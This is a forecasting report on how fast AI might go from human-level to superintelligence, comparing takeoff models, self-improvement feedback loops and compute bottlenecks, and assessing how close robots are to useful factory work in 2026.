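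Davidson's model would probably now give a crossing of less than three years. His main runs assume that AGI would take about 10³⁶ operations to train with the algorithms of 2020. He also tried a lower median of about 10³¹, which brought AGI forward from 2043 to 2033 and cut the crossing to 1.7 years. Progress since then fits the lower figure better. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post that introduces a newer forecasting model, chips and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and his model with updated inputs gives AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

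The same post offers a cruder check based on revenue. At the end of 2025, the revenue of leading AI companies was growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, it would take about twenty months to rise from $10 trillion a year, the value of Davidson's starting point, to $100 trillion. The post describes this extrapolation as somewhat silly, since every fast-growing technology business so far has levelled off. Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may be much less than the work is worth.

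### From human level to superintelligence

Davidson's crossing ends with AI that can replace all human cognitive work, so the window lasts a little longer than the crossing. He thinks superintelligence would follow within a year unless people deliberately slowed down. In an example that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he supposes that 20,000 good researchers currently take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. By the time AGI arrives, the easy discoveries have been made and the next doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million years. But the computers that trained the AGI could run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. Dividing the work among them gives about two weeks for the doubling, but Davidson allows a month.

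The example assumes that 100 million researchers can usefully work at once. Davidson accepts that they might have to wait for experiments or months-long training runs, but he still expects superintelligence within a year. Adding that year to the crossing gives a window of up to about four years from the 20 per cent mark, or under three with the lower training requirement.

The AI Futures Project models this last part of the window in much more detail. It divides progress into three stages, in which AI automates coding, then research judgement, and then the whole process of improvement.

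The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters extend the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. They then adjust the trend because investment, chips and electricity may grow more slowly, and because AI's help with its own development should speed up progress.

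Even with unlimited programmers, a laboratory must decide which experiments to run on a limited supply of chips and work out what the results mean. The forecasters call this skill "research taste". The second stage ends when AI has as much research taste as the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people. How long this takes depends on how good AI's judgement already is when coding is automated, how quickly that judgement improves, and how much the shortage of chips for experiments slows the work.

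In the third stage, AI improves itself. Superintelligence here means that AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some simulations, each improvement comes faster than the one before, and AI reaches superintelligence within months of the end of the second stage. In others, each improvement takes longer than the last, and self-improvement stalls until more chips are available.

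Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, published the model's results with his own settings and then the odds he actually believed.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

More than half of the model's runs therefore take longer than three years, but Lifland's own median is between one and three. He had two main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model. Laboratories with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. The model also leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip manufacturing and the rest of the economy. These change more slowly than software, but Lifland thought AI might affect them substantially within a year. This second reason accounts for his larger adjustment, which raised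 the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. If software improvements alone were not enough, he thought a large supply of new chips probably would be within that time.

Lifland thought undiscovered mistakes in the model would, on balance, make its takeoffs too fast, but he gave more weight to reasons for thinking they were too slow. These are judgements, and many of the model's inputs are guesses too. Kokotajlo, who now works on the project, also shifted his odds towards a faster takeoff, though he trusts the model less on the length of takeoff than on its date. In the simulations, an early Automated Coder tends to bring a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo doubts that a late one would bring a slow takeoff, because there would be so many more chips by then.

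The window opens before AI can replace every programmer at a leading laboratory, so none of these figures covers all of it. A robot firm might raise money and build its first factory before that point, and still have the one to three years in Lifland's forecast after it.

### Slower than *AI 2027*

The same group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a very fast takeoff, in April 2025. For its takeoff model, the forecasters used a different method. They listed milestones between a superhuman coder, which is slightly more capable than an Automated Coder, and superintelligence. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research. If people needed ten years for a step, and AI made research five times as fast at the start of the step and twenty times as fast at the end, the step would take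 between six months and two years.

The December 2025 model gives a slower median takeoff than the earlier model. AI Futures Project forecasters found that 38 per cent of its runs from a superhuman coder to superintelligence were at least as fast as the old median. That old median was probably under three years, since 43 per cent of runs finish within three years even when counted from Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone. The main reason for the change is a new estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves, based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other skills.

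The newer model also gives fewer extreme results in both directions. The older one held the supply of chips fixed, so if software progress slowed, nothing else could make up for it and takeoff could take a very long time. In the newer one the supply keeps growing, so takeoff usually finishes eventually even when software progress is slow.

### Earlier dates and longer windows are different things

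Forecast dates in these models can change without changing the length of the window. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of faster progress in coding by AI. Their medians for AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the time between the two milestones hardly changed.

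The earlier dates, though, leave less time for useful robots to work, because faster progress in coding doesn't make grippers more reliable or gearboxes cheaper at the same rate. If superintelligence comes eighteen months sooner and useful robots come only six months sooner, the robots have a year less to work before superintelligence arrives, even if takeoff takes as long as before.

A second update, later in 2026, did change the length. The forecasters had previously assumed that a better algorithm improves AI immediately. In practice a laboratory must first train a new model with it, and including that training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves, which has the opposite effect. Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecasts for the first time, made two rough corrections for things the model leaves out.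 He set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the model's runs, to allow for unforeseen delays. He also capped takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances of each, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. His takeoff ends when AI matches top experts, which is somewhat short of superintelligence.

The second update also clarified that all these forecasts assume developers go as fast as they technically can. The group covers a deliberate slowdown in a separate scenario, *AI 2040*.

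The dates depend heavily on a few assumptions. In February 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published Thomas Kwa's alternative to the AI Futures Project's model, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa cut the number of inputs from 33 to eight, partly because one of the original inputs could by itself move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That input controls whether the length of tasks AI can handle grows faster than exponentially, and Kwa thought nobody could measure it well. The second 2026 update made the forecasters less dependent on it by adding two other ways to date the Automated Coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

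In Kwa's model, AI does its share of research so fast that only the human share takes time. If AI does a fraction f of the work, people can concentrate on the rest, and the speed-up from automation is

1 ÷ (1 − f)

In Kwa's model, AI that does half of the research work doubles the effective labour, and AI that does 99 per cent multiplies it by a hundred. Kwa assumed that AI never does all of the work, one of several choices he made to keep the model cautious. The limited supply of chips also keeps research output from rising in proportion to labour. His median date for 99 per cent automation of AI research is 2032.

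Kwa presents this as a model of dates, not of takeoff, because it leaves out superhuman research judgement, which could greatly speed up the last stage. But his inputs imply a duration for an earlier stretch. He assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research work in January 2026, and in his model it then takes between six and seven years to reach 99 per cent. Davidson's median for a similar stretch, from 20 to 100 per cent of AI research tasks, is 4.3 years. Kwa's implied duration is about as uncertain as Davidson's, since under Kwa's assumptions going from 50 to 99 per cent takes between about a thousand and two hundred million times as much effective compute.

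Change can be fast even during a six-year climb to 99 per cent. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its level at the start of 2026.

### Where the robots and factories come in

All of these models measure progress in cognitive work and represent physical production only roughly. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures takeoff by cognitive tasks alone, so takeoff can finish in his model without a single useful robot. The model does include machinery and buildings as a general stock that limits how much the economy can produce. It also includes chip production, with a delay between designing a better chip and making it.

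These limits affect production much more than research. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour with no new equipment would speed up chip research about a hundredfold but raise world output only several times over. If the same were true of robot research, engineers would have excellent designs long before they had the factories to build them.

Growth in Davidson's simulations also comes discouragingly late, with most of the economic boom in the last two years of the crossing. In the median case, five years before AI can do all cognitive work, world output is doubling every 8.4 years. Two years before, it is doubling every 2.4 years, and one year before, every 0.7 years. Even this is too optimistic, because firms in the model can use new AI as soon as it exists, and Davidson warns that the growth rates are probably too high. In another summary, he guessed that AI would take about ten years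 to go from actually doing 20 per cent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 per cent, provided people keep it under control. On that guess, AI's abilities would reach the end of the crossing about seven years before the economy did.

GATE's economy grows sooner. Epoch AI reports growth of 12 per cent a year once AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. That figure allows for nervous investors and for workers who cannot easily change jobs. But it also depends on the assumption that AI without a body can replace human labour at every task, including manual work, so GATE can't show whether there would be time to build robots. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI would probably need equipment such as robots, and that leaving this out produces some unrealistic results. With the default settings, for instance, the world immediately starts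 spending a fifth of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on developing AI.

Lifland shortened his forecast because he expected AI to speed up chip manufacturing. AI that helps robot firms build factories faster would also help chip firms do so, and new chip plants bring superintelligence closer. Faster construction would bring the first robots sooner, but it may also shorten the window in which they have to recover their cost.

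| Model | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Duration | Physical production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, main runs | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Median 2.9 years; 80% of runs between 0.8 and 12.5; then under a year to superintelligence | Chips and general equipment, but no robots |
| Davidson, lower training requirement | The same | The same | Median 1.7 years; 80% of runs between 0.5 and 6.1 | The same |
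| *GATE* | Automation begins to rise above its present level | AI can do all tasks | Depends on the user's settings | Chips and general equipment; AI does manual work without robots |
| *AI 2027* takeoff model, as the AI Futures Project describes it | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median probably under three years | No; chip supply stays fixed |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Lifland's settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Under one year: 26%; under three years: 43% | Chip supply grows, but AI does not speed it up |
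| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Under one year: 30%; under three years: 60% | Allowed for by judgement |
| METR | AI can do 25–50% of AI research work (January 2026) | AI can do 99% of it | Six to seven years | No; chip supply follows a fixed forecast |

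## Could AI capability jump before the physical economy changes?

AI could in principle become far more capable while factories, power stations and robots changed little, because a laboratory can improve its software on the chips it already has. How suddenly this could happen depends largely on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Several recent estimates put that effect close to the level at which progress would hold a steady pace, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

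### Three feedback loops

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI. In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips, which can run more or stronger AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, and the extra chips run more AI.

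The software loop can run on existing equipment, so it needs only the time to test an idea and train a model with it. In the chip design loop, a better design helps only after a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them. Existing factories can make many new designs, but some designs need new manufacturing machines. The chip production loop by definition needs new factories, along with the power supplies and materials to run them. People would see it coming because it would begin with the construction of those factories.

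Only the software loop can therefore produce a jump in capability before industry changes. Robot makers have more reason to worry about this loop than the others, because the jump could come before their factories open.

### When the software loop accelerates

AI research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which developers can do only once. The loop accelerates only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

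Forecasters express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose people have put 1,000 person-years into AI software, and AI then takes over the research. If r is 1, doubling the software's efficiency takes another 1,000 person-years of work, and the next doubling takes 2,000. But after the first doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the second doubling takes exactly as long as the first. If r is 2, the first doubling takes only 414 person-years of work and the second takes 586. With twice as many researchers, the second doubling is finished in about 70 per cent of the time the first took.

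The loop accelerates if r is greater than 1. Epoch AI explains that in the conventional model, forecasters can judge whether r exceeds 1 from past data by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown.

A second number, b, is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, shared among twice as many researchers, which gives the formula that the AI Futures Project uses:

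b = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes t months, then n doublings take

t × (1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b)

months, or n × t if b is exactly 1. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The table shows how long they would take from two invented starting points.

| r | b | Ten doublings, if the first takes four months | Ten doublings, if the first takes half a month |
|---|---|---|---|
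| 2.1 | 0.7 | 13 months | Under 2 months |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 2.7 years | 4 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 years | 5 months |
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 8.7 years | 13 months |

If the first doubling takes four months and r is slightly above 1, the loop accelerates, and in this simple formula efficiency eventually becomes infinite, but the first ten doublings still take well over two years. A jump within about a year requires an r of around 2.

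The last column shows another way a steep jump could happen. In Davidson's example in the previous section, 100 million copies of a new AGI could together complete a doubling in about two weeks. Starting at that pace, ten doublings take only 13 months, even if each takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. A sudden, enormous increase in the number of researchers can therefore produce a jump even if progress doesn't accelerate afterwards. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so ten is only an example.

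### Estimates of r and b

The AI Futures Project estimated b for the stage after AI has taken over all AI research. It looked at successive doublings of the factor by which AI speeds up research, counting only the effect of better research taste. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, so better taste alone does not produce acceleration. But the doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations. In 17 per cent, b is below 0.7, roughly the value in *AI 2027*'s very fast takeoff. The share with b below 0.7 rises to about 35 per cent among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

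These figures exclude new chips and further improvements in automated coding. The full model includes both, so its takeoffs are faster than the values of b suggest.

Estimates of r vary at least as much. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, lists earlier estimates based on the history of different kinds of software. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Forethought's researchers have suggested a range of 1 to 4. The uncertainty around most of these figures includes values above and below 1.

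The usual model measures AI progress with a single number and assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks.

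In his model, the loop keeps accelerating indefinitely only if the returns to progress in efficiency and in capability are both above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks AI can do come to need almost no computing power, but progress is held back by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves fast enough, a laboratory has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce grows too slowly to sustain the acceleration.

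Tadepalli then estimates both returns from recent data. For efficiency, he estimates that the computation AI needs to do the same task equally well falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two rates, which is 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. He assumes that research tasks vary in length much as METR's test tasks do, so that each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from bigger computers, he gets a return of 3.45.

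Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. He warns against reading this as a 49 per cent probability, because the data are too poor and he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency would be the bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

Tadepalli's results are more informative about acceleration than about a steep jump. The median of the weaker return is 0.99, and 95 per cent of the simulations fall between 0.44 and 2.21. The value of about 2.1 in the table's first row is near the top of that range. If the formula for b is a fair guide, most of the simulations that accelerate do so gently. But he treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, whereas the AI Futures Project expects that ability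 to drive the fastest takeoffs. He also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### Would AI researchers run out of chips?

That omission matters because a vast AI workforce might have to wait for experiments, as Davidson accepts. This is the main objection to a jump driven by software alone.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how serious the problem is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024 to see how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when salaries rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing.

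If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, scarce chips limit research effort no matter how much AI labour is added. The loop could then accelerate without limit only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

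They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, research needs computing power of any kind, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58, so labour substitutes easily for chips. In the second, research needs experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which become more expensive as those models grow. The elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

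The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments in 2024 and 10 per cent for final training runs. A constant ratio above a third would leave the elasticities unchanged, but both could be wrong if the ratio has changed a lot over the years.

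Even a true ceiling on research effort might be quite high. Suppose chips and labour matter equally to research and the number of chips is fixed. Unlimited AI labour would only double research effort if the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.5, but would multiply it by 16 if the elasticity were 0.8. In the 16-fold case, if progress kept pace with effort, a laboratory would at first do a year's research in about three weeks. Progress would slow down later as ideas became harder to find, but AI might have become much more capable by then.

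Better researchers might also need fewer chips. They could discard bad ideas before testing them, or learn from small experiments what used to take large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the chips that one full-size test would need. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change whether the loop explodes. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. The AI Futures Project in effect answers the objection this way, since its model limits the supply of chips for experiments but lets researchers with better taste learn more from them.

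Computing power could be a bottleneck in another way. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that language-model algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only about 1.5-fold for small ones. Some discoveries seem to pay off only when developers have enough chips to use them. In an extreme version,

capability = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A also reaches 100, and after that they add nothing. AI could then do brilliant software research and still have to wait for new chip factories before the next big advance. A jump that depended on new factories would leave more time for robots.

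Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns. People working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, and some steps cannot start until others have finished. If the speed of progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many researchers would make it ten times as fast. Epoch AI has argued that such limits could delay an explosion. They would particularly weaken the case in the last column of the table, which relies on a vast workforce dividing up the work of the first doubling.

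AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Cunningham and colleagues think this will probably produce growth spurts, because some of the gains are limited. For example, if a program already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. Once AI has made several gains like that, progress again depends on the parts it cannot improve.

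### If the wider economy changes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that AI would automate a broad range of ordinary work before it could take over AI research completely. Research requires sound judgement and the ability to carry out long projects and deal with unfamiliar problems, and AI with those abilities could do many other jobs too. If they are right, the economy would change visibly before any jump in capability, and a robot industry would have time to grow.

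A review of growth models by the economists Trammell and Korinek suggests that broad automation would matter more for economic growth than automating research alone. In these models, fully automating production greatly raises growth by itself, because machines can then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This difference in economic effect doesn't show which kind of automation will come first.

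The loops may also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors makes growth explode within six years. If so little automation outside software is enough, AI could take off before it transforms most industries. Six years is still a long time compared with the fastest forecasts.

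The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a jump. They argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, whose effects will spread over decades because organisations, laws and working habits change slowly. Robot makers would then have plenty of time, but their customers would be slow to adopt robots. Even if adoption is slow elsewhere, an AI company could still use its own AI, because it would not have to persuade a hospital or a regulator first.

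So far, AI seems to have affected technical work more than business as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment over the past three years. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Both surveys rely on people's own impressions, and people who work with AI may exaggerate its benefits. Still, the results fit a scenario where AI speeds up AI research first better than one where it automates the broader economy first.

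The wider economy still helps pay for AI, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors provide most of the laboratories' money, so AI can advance for some time if those investors expect broad automation.

The same economists describe a middle case, in which AI speeds up in narrow areas while the economy changes little. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. Progress would be fastest where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in software, mathematics and games, and slower where answers are harder to check. Robot ability could easily be among the slower areas, because a task such as loading a dishwasher without breaking anything has to be tested in the physical world. A narrow acceleration would not by itself amount to superintelligence, so it would not end the time available for building useful robots and factories. Robot makers would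 have to watch for signs of it spreading, for instance if AI working on narrow problems found a way for machines to learn new tasks from very few examples.

### Is the loop already running?

AI now does a substantial part of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this happened at one company. People wrote the code themselves until about 2023, then began asking chatbots for short pieces, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures of how much AI contributes to this work.

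- At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude, its Mythos Preview model did better than the people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Models released in 2025 had managed 50 per cent.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

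None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and the hundredfold rise in OpenAI's spending on AI assistance doesn't show how much that spending achieves.

METR tested the value of AI research more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants' 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1 per cent improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4 per cent. The AI models have made only small contributions so far.

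*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. AI can likewise make discoveries and then run out of those it is able to make. To sustain the loop of AI improving AI, each generation would have to make discoveries the previous one could not, as well as work faster.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the software loop is strong enough to keep accelerating. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Their condition is

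R × E × C > 1

R is the return to research, similar to r. E is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the index, and C is the number of points AI gains from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

They put R at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. C is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The next doubling requires roughly twice the research effort, so to pass the test, each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would pass if switching models made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

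The actual effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is 9 per cent a point. They would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and human labour is only one of the inputs to research. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, although the effect of each point seems to be growing.

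This conclusion is fragile because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, including the stages after initial training. If that is right and nothing else changes, R is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent. With 2.5-fold progress, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. Tadepalli's simulations depend heavily on a closely related quantity, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of his uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates, more than all his other inputs put together.

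OpenAI's hundredfold increase also makes R harder to estimate. If laboratories are putting in much more research effort than before but progress has not sped up to match, the return to that effort is lower than the older figures suggest.

Two of the paper's economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a forecasting exercise that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. His prediction could come true without a lasting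 acceleration, because fully automated research still slows down after the initial burst if r is below 1.

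## Is moderately capable AI enough to make robots useful?

AI well short of AGI can already run robots in narrow, repetitive jobs, though the robots are usually slower than people. Nobody has yet shown a robot that can enter an unfamiliar workplace and do whatever manual work it finds there. The more AI must improve before robots become widely useful, the less time there will be to build and sell them before a steep jump in capability. If widely useful robots required AGI, there would be very little time, since Davidson expects superintelligence within about a year of AGI.

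### What a general-purpose robot needs

To make an espresso in a café, a robot needs to plan the steps, such as grinding the beans, pressing them down, locking the filter holder into the machine and fetching a cup. It also needs enough control over its arms to carry out each step without spilling. To be worth buying, it must do this hundreds of times with few mistakes, and its joints and grippers must last for months or years.

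Language models already help with the planning. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that they run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. But written text contains very little about how hard to press, or how to adjust a grip when cloth starts to slip, so models have to learn fine control from recordings of movement. Reliability comes largely from practice at the particular job. Durability depends on mechanical engineering, and better software does little to keep a finger joint from wearing out.

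It is easy to underestimate how much reliability a factory needs. On average,

time between failures = time per task ÷ failure rate

A robot that loads a part every 15 seconds and succeeds 98 per cent of the time fails about every twelve minutes. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, it must succeed 99.95 per cent of the time. A video of one successful attempt does not show which of these success rates a robot has.

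### How a control model learns

The American company Physical Intelligence has published detailed accounts of how it trains robots. Training starts with teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot.

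The company takes a vision-language model, which has already learned from the web to connect pictures with words, and adds a smaller network that produces movements. Engineers call the combination a vision-language-action model. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the camera images and the instruction. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that sends most of its robots 50 commands a second. The model plans one second of movement at a time, and the robot carries out the first third or half of that plan before switching to a new one.

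Two other models guide the movements. A planner breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator then draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which can show how the gripper should hold the handle. Because the image generator learned from web pictures and videos, it can supply knowledge missing from the robot recordings. In one test, the recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the other way. The robot needed the generated pictures to move food from the microwave to the fridge.

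A person can also act as the planner. People got the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer by giving it instructions one step at a time, although the company had recorded no demonstrations of that task. Engineers then trained the planner on those instructions, and the robot did about as well alone. Better language and image models can therefore make robots more useful without new recordings of movement, as long as the robot already has the basic skills.

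The last stage is practice on the job. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A separate network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. Engineers use it to judge each stretch of movement:

gain = steps expected before − steps expected after − steps taken

If the network predicted 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30 more, the robot has gained 20 steps. The software labels all human corrections as good, as well as any movement with a high enough gain. The control model trains on both good and bad movements with their labels, and when the robot is working, the model's instructions include the "good" label.

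Practice more than doubled the robots' successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failures. The robots made 1,920 practice attempts at assembling cardboard boxes, in two rounds. Even if each attempt took ten minutes, that would be only 320 hours of robot time. Training of this kind would fit easily within the year that Davidson's standard allows an organisation to adapt AI to a job.

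In Physical Intelligence's own tests, the newer model often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks it was trained on, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on unfamiliar tasks or with an unfamiliar robot. The 2025 model made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Those runs are better evidence of endurance than of accuracy, because on most tasks the model still failed up to a tenth of the time. The time limits were also generous, at 200 seconds for a T-shirt and ten minutes for a box.

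### Robots at work in 2026

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) say that most buyers of humanoid robots so far have wanted them for research or marketing. They say this is because most humanoids can do little useful work.

Some robots do work in factories. For most of 2025, a Figure 02 robot from the American company Figure placed metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW reported that the robot had helped build more than 30,000 cars, according to MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that it placed 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Carmakers rarely publish how long people take to do the same work, so outsiders cannot tell whether that is fast. The robot did a single operation in an area BMW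 had prepared for it, while the people nearby moved between jobs and dealt with anything unexpected.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that ZhaoFeng, a Chinese bearing maker, has fifteen humanoids from Leju Robotics loading parts. The robots could not hold the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Together they handled just over 60,000 parts in a year. A skilled worker there takes about 15 seconds a part and could load that many in 250 hours, or roughly six weeks of work.

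Manufacturers' own figures need careful reading. In July 2026 Aitu, a Chinese sewing technology company, claimed a 97 per cent success rate at separating pieces of fabric, but the figure covered only one product category and one type of fabric (Xinhua, *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026). A month earlier, Aitu's chief executive had told 潮新闻 that the robot was only 20 to 30 per cent as efficient as a human (*人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？*, 2026). At a quarter of human speed, a robot that worked three shifts would do three quarters of what one person does in one shift. The 潮新闻 reporter also found that engineers had taken the humanoids at a Zeekr car factory back to the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers had repeatedly turned down his requests to visit, usually giving the same reason.

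The best results come from short trials. PIABOT Robotics told Xinhua that its G2 robot had completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at an electronics plant. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a robot that averaged three errors per eight-hour shift would still complete about one shift in twenty without an error.

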